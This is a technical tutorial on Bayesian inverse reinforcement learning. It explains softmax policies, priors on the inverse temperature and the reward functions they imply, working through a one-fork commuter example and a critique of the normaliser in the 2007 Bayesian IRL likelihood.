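# Softmax policies and inverse-temperature priors in inverse reinforcement learning

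## Inferring rewards from imperfect behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function, the numbers that express what the agent wants, from its observed behaviour and a model of its environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the rewards and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns them. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem under its present name in 1998, although control theorists had worked on essentially the same problem since the 1960s. *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2015) lists predicting taxi drivers' routes and timing liver transplants to suit patients' preferences among its uses.

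Ramachandran and Amir argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) for inferring an agent's rewards, rather than imitating its actions directly, because rewards transfer to new environments. Copied actions may no longer work when the environment changes, but an observer who knows the agent's rewards can compute new behaviour that serves the same goal.

People, animals and machines all make mistakes, so a method that infers rewards from actions has to allow for error. A common approach is to assume a softmax policy, which makes better actions more probable. A parameter called the inverse temperature, β, sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) still call the softmax policy the standard model in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An observer who does not know β can put a probability distribution on it, which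 implies a distribution over policies for each reward function the agent might have.

### States, actions and values

IRL usually models the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of reaching each next state from a given state and action), a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

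A very small MDP is enough for most purposes. A commuter reaches the same fork every morning and takes either the river path (action A) or the main road (action B). Either way, she is back at the fork the next morning, so the MDP has one state and two actions. In this example, her reward is 1 for the river path and 0 for the main road, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns. Always taking the river path has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Always taking the main road has a value of 0, and tossing a coin each morning to choose between them has a value of 5.

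The optimal action value, Q*(s, a), is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s now and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and E averages over where the transition might lead. For the commuter, Q*(A) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and Q*(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. One morning on the main road costs her only 1, because the definition has her back on the river path the next day. That difference is the value gap, Δ. An optimal policy is one that only ever takes actions with the highest Q* in their state.

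Here the gap in value equals the gap in reward. The two gaps can differ when an action changes where the agent ends up. Suppose that one trip by the main road had an immediate reward of 0 but permanently moved her to an office where every later trip is worth 2. Then Q*(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 and Q*(A) = 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, so the main road would be the better choice despite its lower immediate reward.

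### What the behaviour leaves open

The observer knows the fork and the discount factor but not the reward R, and watches the commuter for ten mornings. Suppose first that the commuter takes the river path on all ten. Rewards of 1 for the river path and 0 for the other route make that optimal, but so do 100 and 0, 6 and 5, or 0 and 0. The last pair works because every policy is optimal when all actions have the same reward, so a constant reward fits any behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell treated this degeneracy as the key issue of the field and addressed it with heuristics that prefer rewards which separate the observed policy from its rivals as sharply as possible.

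Several sensible reward functions can also fit the same behaviour. In a four-state example from Ramachandran and Amir, the agent keeps returning to a state s1, from which the same action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and on to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. The agent may value s1, or it may value s2 or s3 and pass through s1 to get there. Bajgar and colleagues note that even in the limit of many demonstrations, several reward functions can explain the behaviour equally well.

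Reward functions that predict the same actions now can predict different ones when something changes. Suppose a toll worth 2 is added to the river path. A commuter with rewards of 100 for the river path and 0 for the main road pays it, while one with rewards of 1 and 0 switches to the main road. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) centre their analysis on this problem in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They also point out that the ambiguity remains whether one assumes an optimal agent or a softmax one.

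The second difficulty is that agents make mistakes. Suppose the commuter instead took the river path on eight mornings and the main road on two. The examples from here on use these ten choices. Her true rewards are still 1 and 0, but on two mornings she was tired or thinking about something else. An optimal agent with those rewards takes the main road with probability zero. An observer who assumes strict optimality must therefore give the true reward function a probability of zero after the first such trip, and no later evidence can raise that probability.

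Assuming strict optimality rules out the true reward function and leaves only degenerate ones that give the two routes exactly equal value, because only then may an optimal agent take both. If the observer began with a smooth prior over rewards, exact ties had zero probability from the start, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero.

Imperfect behaviour can also be handled without probabilities. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, observe that IRL still typically assumes an optimal demonstrator, though real data often come from fallible raters and robot operators of mixed skill. They set an upper limit on how much value each demonstrator loses and keep every reward function consistent with that limit. Suppose a commuter takes the main road one morning in five and the river path on the others, rewards are non-negative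 and sum to 1, and the allowed loss is 0.2 a morning. The method then keeps every reward for the river path between 0.375 and 1. This range includes the true value of 1, but also 0.5, at which she is indifferent, and lower values, at which she prefers the main road. Unlike a Bayesian approach, the method gives no way to judge one of these rewards more likely than another.

### Two priors instead of one

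Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probability that the observer gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data if a given hypothesis is true. The posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the data, is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses sum to one.

Suppose there are just two hypotheses, held to be equally probable. Either the commuter prefers the river path (rewards 1 and 0) or she prefers the main road (0 and 1). To apply Bayes' theorem, the observer needs the probability of the ten choices under each hypothesis. A reward function alone doesn't assign probabilities to actions, so a complete IRL problem must also specify how rewards relate to actions. Lazzati and Metelli call this link the "model of behavior".

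Suppose she takes her preferred route on 80% of mornings. If she prefers the river path, the probability of her particular sequence of choices is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. If she prefers the main road, it is 0.2⁸ × 0.8², or about 0.0000016. The first probability is 4,096 times the second, and the observer ends up 99.98% sure that she prefers the river path.

The observer made up the 80% figure. A more honest observer might say that she is either careful, and takes her preferred route 90% of the time, or careless, and takes it only 60% of the time, and that these are equally probable whichever route she prefers. Combining the two possible preferences with the two levels of care gives four hypotheses.

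| Preferred route | How often she takes it | Prior | Probability of the ten choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River path | 90% | 0.25 | 0.00430 | 0.596 |
| River path | 60% | 0.25 | 0.00269 | 0.372 |
| Main road | 90% | 0.25 | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 |
| Main road | 60% | 0.25 | 0.00024 | 0.033 |

Adding up the rows for each preference gives 96.7% for the river path and 3.3% for the main road. The same ten choices now give odds of about 30 to 1 for the river path, down from about 4,000 to 1. Nearly all of the fall comes from the bottom row, where she prefers the main road but is bad at acting on that preference. The probability that she is careful has also risen, from 50% to just under 60%.

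Each row of the table pairs a reward function with a policy, and its prior is the product of two numbers: the probability of the reward function, and the probability of the policy given that reward function. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, set up the general case in the same way:

p(R, π) = p(R) × p(π | R)

The first factor is the reward prior and the second is the policy prior. After observing states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …, which together make up the data D, the posterior on rewards is

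p(R | D) ∝ p(R) × ∫ [ π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … ] p(π | R) dπ

The integral replaces the sum over rows. For a given reward function, it averages the probability of the observed actions over every policy that an agent with that reward function might follow, weighting each policy by its prior probability. The transition probabilities cancel because they are the same for every reward function and policy.

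The policy prior prevents a slip from ruling out the true reward function. As long as it gives some probability to policies that occasionally take the worse action, two mornings on the main road count as evidence against a preference for the river path without disproving it. The reward prior plays a smaller role, in the ambiguity problem. If two reward functions lead to the same policy prior, the integral is the same for both, so the odds between them stay where the reward prior set them, whatever the data.

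### From a fixed confidence to a prior on policies

Ramachandran and Amir gave the first Bayesian treatment of IRL. They assumed that the expert follows a fixed policy and tries to maximise total reward, rather than, for instance, taking random actions to explore. The probability of an action then rises exponentially with its Q* value, at a rate set by a parameter that represents the observer's confidence in the expert. They acknowledged in a footnote that the evidence also depends on this parameter, but found it simpler to treat it as given. In the terms above, their policy prior puts all its probability on a single policy for each reward function, as the 80% calculation did. However, Choi and Kim found in their experiments that the accuracy of the inferred rewards is sensitive to the value chosen for the parameter.

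Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis approached the problem as one of preference elicitation, the branch of statistical decision theory that studies which outcomes a decision maker prefers and by how much. In this framing, the agent's preferences and its policy are separate unknowns, and each needs a prior. They called the earlier likelihood an "ad hoc choice" and replaced it with an explicit prior on policies, using a softmax rule with a gamma distribution (a standard family for positive numbers) on the inverse temperature.

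They tested this on randomly generated MDPs and mazes, where the true rewards were known. The best policy for the inferred rewards lost less value than the demonstrator's own policy, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. This is a good argument for inferring rewards rather than imitating the demonstrator, since a perfect imitator would have copied the mistakes. However, the demonstrators were simulated softmax agents, so the result only covers the case where the assumed link between rewards and behaviour is correct. Their companion paper, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011), describes a parametric form such as the softmax as "rather awkward and hard to justify", and offers a model that reverses the order, with a prior on policies and then a distribution over rewards given the policy.

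### What the modeller has to decide

Someone who keeps the original order, rewards first and then policies, faces a series of choices, and the later ones depend on the earlier.

1. Fix the environment: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and γ. This includes deciding what rewards attach to. Ramachandran and Amir let them depend on the state alone, to avoid overfitting, which would not work for the commuter unless each route became a state of its own.
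2. Choose the reward prior. A Gaussian or Laplacian suits problems where most states hardly matter, and a beta distribution suits those with a few goals. A uniform prior looks neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli show that equal weight on all rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies more probable than others before any data arrive.
3. Choose the rule that links rewards to actions, and have a reason for it. For a softmax this means deciding which action values go into it: Q*, or values that take the agent's own future randomness into account.
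4. Fix the unit of reward. Doubling every reward changes a softmax policy exactly as doubling β does, so a statement about β means little until the unit is settled.
5. Choose the prior on β, or defend a single value.
6. Compute the posterior and decide how to summarise it. Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning with the average reward under the posterior minimises the expected loss of value. Yet Choi and Kim built a five-state chain in which the average reward recommends an action that contradicts a flawless record of optimal choices, while the single most probable reward function does not.
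7. Compare the fitted model with the behaviour, and replace the softmax if the agent's mistakes are of a kind that it cannot produce.

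## Writing down the softmax policy and the prior it defines

The softmax policy gives action a in state s the probability

π(a | s) = exp(β × Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q*(s, b))

where the sum runs over every action b available in s. The numerator turns each action value into a positive weight. The denominator, called the normaliser, makes the probabilities in each state add up to one.

For the commuter, Q* is 10 for the river path and 9 for the main road. With β = 1, the weights are e¹⁰, about 22,026, and e⁹, about 8,103. She takes the river path with probability 22,026 / 30,129, or 0.731.

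Dividing the probability of one action by that of another removes the normaliser, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [ π(A | s) / π(B | s) ] = β × (Q*(s, A) − Q*(s, B)) = β × Δ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of A against B. Each unit increase in the value gap multiplies the odds of choosing the better action by e^β. The commuter's odds are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

The softmax policy depends only on the differences between action values, so adding the same number to every action value in a state doesn't change it. A commuter choosing between values of 1,000 and 999 picks the worse option as often as one choosing between 10 and 9. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues account for this by tracking how the uncertainties in different action values are correlated, since behaviour provides little information about their common level. Subtracting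 the largest action value in each state before exponentiating also avoids numbers too large for the computer to represent, without changing the policy.

The odds between two actions don't depend on which other actions are available, either. Suppose the river path splits into a left bank and a right bank, each worth 10. The odds between either bank and the main road are still e to 1, but with two banks the main road's share falls from 26.9% to 15.5%. The predicted rate of mistakes therefore depends on what the modeller counts as a separate action.

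At β = 0, all the weights are equal, so the agent chooses uniformly at random. As β grows without limit, the policy approaches the greedy one, which always takes the action with the highest Q*, choosing uniformly among any that tie. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes β as a measure of how close to optimal the expert is.

The same terms and symbols can mean different things in different papers. *Showing versus Doing* calls its parameter λ an inverse temperature, but it divides the action values by λ, so a small λ gives near-optimal behaviour and a large one gives random behaviour. In the notation used here, λ is 1/β. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses the same exponential formula, but its Q stands for soft action values.

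### How a prior on β becomes a prior on policies

One can draw a policy from the prior of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis in four steps:

1. Take a reward function R, either a given one or a draw from the reward prior.
2. Solve the Bellman equation for Q*. The environment and γ are known, so R settles every action value.
3. Draw β from its prior.
4. In each state, compute exp(β × Q*) for every action and divide by the sum.

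Nothing random remains after the third step, so each pair of R and β determines one policy. Repeating the last two steps with the same R produces a sample from the policy prior for that reward function. The prior probability of a set of policies is the probability of the values of β that produce them.

Each of the two levels of care in the earlier table corresponds to a value of β. With a value gap of 1, taking the preferred route 90% of the time corresponds to β = ln 9, about 2.20, and taking it 60% of the time corresponds to β = ln 1.5, about 0.41. Giving each level a probability of one half therefore defines a simple prior over β with two equally probable values.

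A continuous prior works the same way. In their experiments, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 1, whose density is e^(−β). For the commuter, the probability that she takes the river path more than a fraction p of the time is then (1 − p)/p, for any p of at least one half. The chance that she is right on more than 90% of mornings is 1 in 9, and on more than 99% it is 1 in 99. Her median reliability is only two in three. A modeller may find that too pessimistic, but it is not obvious from the formula for the gamma density.

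If all actions have the same value, β has no effect, and every draw gives the coin-tossing policy. Constant reward functions, which fit any behaviour under strict optimality, therefore predict only coin-tossing under a softmax. If the commuter took the river path on all ten mornings, rewards of 1 and 0 with β = 1 would give that record a probability of 0.044, against 0.00098 for a constant reward, a ratio of about 45 to 1.

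### The probability of a demonstration

With a softmax, the average over policies in the posterior on rewards becomes an average over one number:

L(R) = ∫ [ π(a₁ | s₁; R, β) × π(a₂ | s₂; R, β) × … ] p(β) dβ

Here π(a | s; R, β) is the softmax policy for reward function R and inverse temperature β, and L(R) is the marginal likelihood of the actions, with β integrated out. Using L(R) in the posterior gives the softmax case of Lemma 1 of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis. The lemma holds for any policy prior as long as the agent's choice depends only on its current state.

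The transition probabilities are missing from L(R), although they do affect how probable the whole demonstration is. Write T(s′ | s, a) for the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in s. For a given policy, the probability of the full record of states and actions is

P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × T(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

The T factors and the starting probability P(s₁) don't depend on R or β, so they come out of the integral as a constant. This constant multiplies the evidence for every reward function, so it cancels between the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule.

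In Ramachandran and Amir's four-state example, an agent in s1 that takes its usual action lands in s2 with probability 0.3. An observer who sees it land there multiplies the probability of the data by 0.3 whether the agent values s1, s2 or s3, so only the choice of action is evidence about the reward.

Q* still depends on the transition probabilities, so a wrong model of the environment gives wrong action values. The T factors also cancel only when the transition probabilities are held fixed. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) writes out these factors, drops them as a constant, and treats unknown transitions separately. An observer learning the transition probabilities from the same demonstration has to keep the factors, because they are the evidence about T.

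The product in L(R) is inside the integral, so a single unknown β governs the whole demonstration, and one slip makes another more probable. Using the two levels of care, the observer gives a commuter who prefers the river path a 25% chance of taking the main road on the first morning. If she takes it, the chance for the next morning rises to 34%, because she now looks more careless.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) prints a likelihood with the integral inside the product, which averages over β separately at every step. The paper's setting has several agents, each playing a softmax response to the others, but the effect is the same with one. Averaging 90% and 60% separately each morning always gives 75%, whatever happened before. This is the same as assuming one fixed policy, so the observer can no longer learn how careful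 she is. The ten choices then favour the river path by 3⁶, or 729 to 1, instead of about 30 to 1.

### Policies on and off the curve

Suppose the commuter also meets a fork on her way home, where taking the wrong road lowers her reward by 2 instead of 1. A policy now consists of two numbers, the probability of choosing correctly at each fork, so the possible policies fill a square. The softmax policies for her reward function form a single curve through it.

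| β | Right at the morning fork (gap 1) | Right at the evening fork (gap 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.41 | 0.600 | 0.692 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 2.20 | 0.900 | 0.988 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |

The curve runs from the uniform policy to the greedy one, and the odds at the evening fork are always the square of the odds at the morning fork. Larger problems also give a curve, but in a space with many more dimensions. In a grid of 100 squares with four moves from each, it takes 300 numbers to specify an arbitrary policy, but for a given reward function, each policy the softmax prior allows is determined by one number, the inverse temperature.

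Now suppose the commuter is right 90% of the time at the morning fork, which she knows well, and only 60% of the time at the evening fork, where she is tired. The morning log-odds of 2.20 over a gap of 1 require β = 2.20, while the evening log-odds of 0.41 over a gap of 2 require β = 0.20. No single β gives both, so her policy lies off the curve. Given her true reward function, the prior assigns zero probability to this policy and to every policy close to it, and so does the posterior, however much data is observed.

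The observer doesn't know the reward function, however, and another one may have a curve that passes through her policy. In a discounted MDP, as Bajgar and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper, each reward function corresponds to exactly one set of optimal action values, and the other way round. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and set Q*(s, a) = log π(a | s) / β. The Bellman equation, solved for the reward, then gives

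R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

With this reward function, the chosen policy is exactly a softmax policy. At β = 1, the tired commuter fits perfectly if a mistake loses 2.20 in reward at the morning fork and 0.41 at the evening fork. The inferred evening loss is less than a fifth of the morning loss, when it is actually twice the morning loss. An observer with plenty of data and a reward prior that leaves the reward for every state-action pair free could therefore get a perfect fit and the wrong rewards. The restriction to a curve has an effect only in combination with what the reward prior already rules out.

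### Ten choices at a fixed β

In the earlier example of a single fork, eight of the ten choices were A and two were B. The two equally probable reward functions are R1, which assigns 1 to A and 0 to B, and R2, which assigns 0 to A and 1 to B.

The gap in favour of A is 1 under R1 and −1 under R2. Each choice of A therefore multiplies the odds for R1 by e^β, and each choice of B divides them by e^β. After eight choices of A and two of B, the odds are e^(8β) / e^(2β) = e^(6β).

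| β | How often she takes her preferred route | Probability of the ten choices under R1 | Odds for R1 over R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0013 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.0059 | 403 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.00004 | about 10¹³ to 1 |

After the same ten mornings, the observer is 65% sure of R1 at β = 0.1, 99.8% sure at β = 1, and almost certain at β = 5. The last figure deserves suspicion because a commuter with β = 5 takes the wrong route only about once in 150 mornings, and this one did so twice in ten if R1 is true. The ten choices are about 140 times less probable under R1 at β = 5 than at β = 1. The odds at β = 5 still strongly favor R1 because the choices are far less probable under R2.

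With β fixed, the odds depend only on how many more times she took A than B. At β = 1, 53 trips by the river path and 47 by the main road give the same odds as eight and two, 403 to 1. But a softmax agent with β = 1 should take the river path about 73 times in a hundred, so 53 is good evidence that this β is wrong. The odds at a fixed β don't reflect this evidence. An observer who averages over β uses it by weighting each value in proportion to how well it accounts for the choices.

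### The likelihood of 2007

Ramachandran and Amir did not write the softmax formula in full. They gave the probability of a single state-action pair as exp(β × Q*(s, a)) divided by a constant Zᵢ, which they left undefined. Multiplying these together, they gave the probability of the whole demonstration as

exp( β × [ Q*(s₁, a₁) + Q*(s₂, a₂) + … ] ) / Z

and described Z as "the appropriate normalizing constant".

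If Zᵢ is the sum of exp(β × Q*) over the actions available in the state, this is the softmax likelihood. That sum depends on the reward function, so the observer must include it when comparing reward functions. If Z is the same for every reward function, it cancels and only the sum of action values affects the comparison. The paper's proof that its sampling algorithm converges quickly relies on a constant Z. Under a uniform reward prior, the proof takes the log posterior to be β times the sum of the Q* values, with no other terms. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis read the model the same way, and this is the likelihood they called ad hoc.

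The original paper gives little justification for the exponential form. It argues that a higher Q* should make an action more likely, and that the exponential form "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with". Many other increasing functions would also satisfy those assumptions. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis conceded in a footnote that a maximum-entropy argument might justify the choice, but noted that the maximum-entropy method they knew of did not use the value function in that way.

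Leaving out the normaliser can change which reward function the observed choices favour, which is a worse problem than a weak justification. Suppose a constant reward function, R0, gives both routes a reward of 1. Under R0 both action values are 10, so the values of the ten observed choices add up to 100. Under R1 they add up to 8 × 10 + 2 × 9 = 98. At β = 1, without the normaliser, the choices favour R0 over R1 by a factor of e², or about 7.4 to 1. With the normaliser, R0 gives each route a probability of 0.5, so the probability of the ten choices is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.00098. Under R1 it is 0.0059, so the choices favour R1 by about 6 to 1.

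If rewards have a maximum, then under a uniform prior and without the normaliser, no reward function can be more probable than one that gives the maximum reward everywhere, whatever the agent did. This is because no action value can exceed the maximum reward divided by (1 − γ), and the constant reward reaches this limit for every action. A prior that favours small rewards would counteract this tendency towards large rewards, but wouldn't remove its cause.

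Omitting the normalisers doesn't affect the comparison between R1 and R2. Both reward functions have one action worth 10 and one worth 9, so their normalisers are equal and cancel, leaving odds of e^(6β). A modeller who tests code only on such symmetrical cases won't notice a missing normaliser.

In experiments from 2011, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that Ramachandran and Amir's method barely improved on the reward function it started from, and they blamed its "very restrictive prior". But the acceptance rule they print for the method uses the exponential of the summed action values, with no normaliser for each state. If they ran that rule, the poor result is weak evidence about how a properly normalised softmax with a fixed β would perform.

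Later papers mostly present the normalised formula as if it had appeared in the 2007 paper. Choi and Kim do this in their review of Bayesian IRL, as do both papers by Bajgar and his colleagues. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) credits Ramachandran and Amir with assuming a softmax demonstrator, and *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents the normalised product as Bayesian IRL and cites them for it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes their likelihood as a logit distribution, another name for the softmax. However, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) reproduces the original expression, with a single Z and the summed action values.

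Ramachandran and Amir probably meant the normalised version, since the probabilities of an agent's possible actions in a state must add up to one. Anyone reimplementing a method that cites the 2007 likelihood should still check whether its code recomputes the denominator for each state and candidate reward function.

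## What would make a softmax the right description of an agent

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found the softmax awkward and "hard to justify", though they had defined a softmax prior themselves one section earlier in the same paper. Their only argument was that a prior on how close the policy comes to optimal is more natural to specify. The softmax is awkward in this respect, because a modeller may well have an opinion about how good the commuter is at getting what she wants, but few people have one about whether her log-odds rise linearly with the value gap.

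At least four sets of premises would justify a softmax. They describe very different commuters, and one of them hardly describes the commuter.

### Reasons the observer cannot see

On the random-utility account, the commuter never makes a mistake. Each morning, each route has its usual value plus a shock, ε, that she knows about and the observer doesn't. The shock might come from rain, a heavy bag, or a friend who is walking by the river. She takes the route with the larger total, and her choices look random only because the observer can't see the shocks.

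The softmax follows if the shocks are independent of each other and come from a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β. This is a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, and apart from a shift in its centre, a shock falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−βx)). With two routes, she takes A whenever ε_B − ε_A is less than the value gap Δ. The difference between two independent Gumbel shocks follows a logistic distribution, so this happens with probability

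1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

which is the softmax for two actions. The largest of several such totals again follows a Gumbel distribution, so the result extends to any number of actions. At β = 1 the shocks have a standard deviation of 1.28. That is more than the gap of 1 between the routes, so they often tip her towards the main road.

Daniel McFadden applied this model to single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) call both the shocks' Gumbel distribution and their independence over time restrictive, and say that economists adopt these assumptions largely to save computation. Normally distributed shocks would be just as natural, but they give no closed-form formula.

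The shape of the shock distribution matters most for large mistakes. At a gap of 1, a commuter with normal shocks of the same spread chooses the better route 70.9% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the softmax commuter. At a gap of 10, the softmax commuter takes the worse route about once in 22,000 mornings, and the commuter with normal shocks about once in 57 million. A single large mistake is therefore much stronger evidence against a reward function if the shocks are normal.

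Independence over time is the easier assumption to violate. If flooding makes the river path muddy for two weeks, the same shock affects all ten observed mornings, and an observer who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be too confident.

### Odds that ignore the other options

The psychologist Duncan Luce assumed a property of choices without assuming what causes them. His choice axiom implies that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. Each option can therefore be given a fixed weight, equal to its odds against a reference option, and the probability of choosing it from any menu is its weight divided by the sum of the weights on that menu.

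Luce's axiom yields a softmax only if we also assume that the weight is an exponential function of the reward, as *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) explains. The axiom would equally allow a weight equal to the reward itself, in which case a commuter choosing between a river path worth 10 and an alternative worth 9 would take the river path with probability 10/19, or 52.6%.

The exponential form follows from a second premise, that adding the same amount to every value never changes her choice probabilities. If the weight on each route also varies smoothly with its value, the weight must be proportional to e^(βQ). A softmax agent therefore responds only to differences in value, and her odds of choosing one route over another don't depend on any third route.

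Both premises restate properties of the softmax formula, so they give little independent reason to believe it. They are more useful as properties to test, and anyone who can change the set of options or raise all their values by the same amount can test them directly.

### The least committed forecast

Suppose an observer knows that three routes are worth 10, 9 and 8 to the commuter, and that her choices average 9.5. Many policies would give that average. She might toss a coin between the best two, or take the best route three mornings in four and the worst on the fourth. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the observer chooses the one of these policies with the largest entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which measures how evenly the probability is spread.

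To find it, attach a multiplier β to the constraint on the average, another to the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero. The result is

log π(a) = β × Q(a) + constant

which is a softmax. In this example β comes out at 0.83, and the three routes get 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%.

Here β is whatever number gives the commuter's choices the required average value, not a trait of hers. For each reward function, a prior on β is therefore a prior on that average, which a modeller could plausibly have a view about.

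*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the principle to IRL. The observer describes each demonstrated route by features such as its length, and requires the model to match each feature's average total across the demonstrations. Each feature gets a multiplier, which serves as its weight in a linear reward function. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the result the "most non-committal" reward consistent with the demonstrations.

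Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe a formal argument for forecasting this way in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected log loss over all the distributions that fit the data. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. This is a good reason for an observer who knows only the commuter's average to use a softmax, but it isn't evidence that her choices follow one. If she took the main road every fifth morning, on a fixed schedule, that observer would still write down a softmax, but one who knew about the schedule would not.

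The same mathematics can also describe the agent. Gleave and Toyer present the model as a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. Rawat and Rust doubt that people value randomising for its own sake, since a person normally cares about a policy only for the rewards it brings.

### A price on departing from habit

The most promising account of a limited agent treats a decision as a trade-off between expected utility and the information processing needed to decide. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) formalizes this trade-off using mathematics from physics, where free energy combines energy and entropy in the same way. An earlier paper, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), derives the trade-off from a set of simple choice axioms.

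The agent starts from a default policy π₀, which is what she would do without thinking, and chooses π to maximise

E[Q(a)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under π of log(π(a)/π₀(a)). It is zero if she sticks to the default and grows as she departs from it. Setting the derivative to zero gives π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(β × Q(a)). The factor 1/β is the penalty per unit of divergence, and as it falls to zero she becomes an ordinary maximiser.

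If the commuter's default is a coin toss and β = 1, the softmax policy raises her expected value by 0.231 and incurs a penalty of 0.111 for departing from that default. Always taking the river path would raise her expected value by 0.5 but incur a penalty of 0.693. She takes the river path 73.1% of the time because a higher probability would add more to the penalty than to her expected value.

The ordinary softmax appears only when the default gives every action the same probability, as *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) notes. Suppose the commuter's default is to take the main road nine times in ten, out of habit. With the same rewards and β = 1, she takes the river path only 23% of the time. An observer who assumes a uniform default concludes that she prefers the main road by 1.2, when she actually prefers the river path by 1.

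Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived the softmax in a related way in 2015. Their agent doesn't know what the options are worth and chooses how much to learn about them, but learning reduces its utility by an amount measured with entropy. Rawat and Rust point out that this models a single decision. In a sequence of decisions, what the agent has learned so far becomes part of the state, and the model has to track the agent's beliefs as they change.

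A single β also implies that thinking takes the same effort everywhere. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Jaillet, 2022) questions this for taxi drivers, who may choose more carefully in some parts of a city than in others. It gives each state its own weight in place of 1/β and learns the weights along with the rewards. This model can fit the tired commuter, who was right 90% of the time in the morning and 60% in the evening, using her true rewards and weights of 0.46 in the morning and 4.9 in the evening.

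### When one choice leads to another

The four accounts give the same formula for a single choice, but they differ when the agent's current choice determines which choices it will have later.

If an agent's later choices will also be softmax choices, she needs a value for the state she is heading to that takes this into account. Under random utility with Gumbel shocks, and under maximum entropy, that value is

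V_soft(s) = (1/β) × log Σ_a exp(β × Q_soft(s, a))

and the soft action value is

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[ V_soft(s′) ]

These equations replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smoother function that is always at least as large. The policy is a softmax over Q_soft instead of over Q*.

A softmax over Q* and a softmax over soft values can give very different probabilities. Suppose β = 1 and there is no discounting. One path ends immediately with a value of 1. The other leads to a state with ten actions, each worth 0.9. Under Q*, the second path is worth 0.9, so a softmax over Q* takes the first path with probability 0.525. The soft value of the second path is log(10 × e^0.9), or 3.20, so a softmax over soft values takes the first path with probability 0.10.

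Under random utility, the extra 2.30 is the value of being able to choose late. When the agent reaches the second state, she will get ten new shocks and take the option with the best total. The largest of ten Gumbel shocks with a mean of zero averages 2.30 at this β. Under maximum entropy, the extra 2.30 comes from the number of routes. There are eleven complete routes with nearly equal rewards, and an observer with no other information gives each of them roughly one chance in eleven.

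When transitions are random, maximising the entropy of whole trajectories also rewards the agent for the environment's randomness. Gleave and Toyer warn that this biases the model towards actions with uncertain outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, and maximising it leads to the soft values above.

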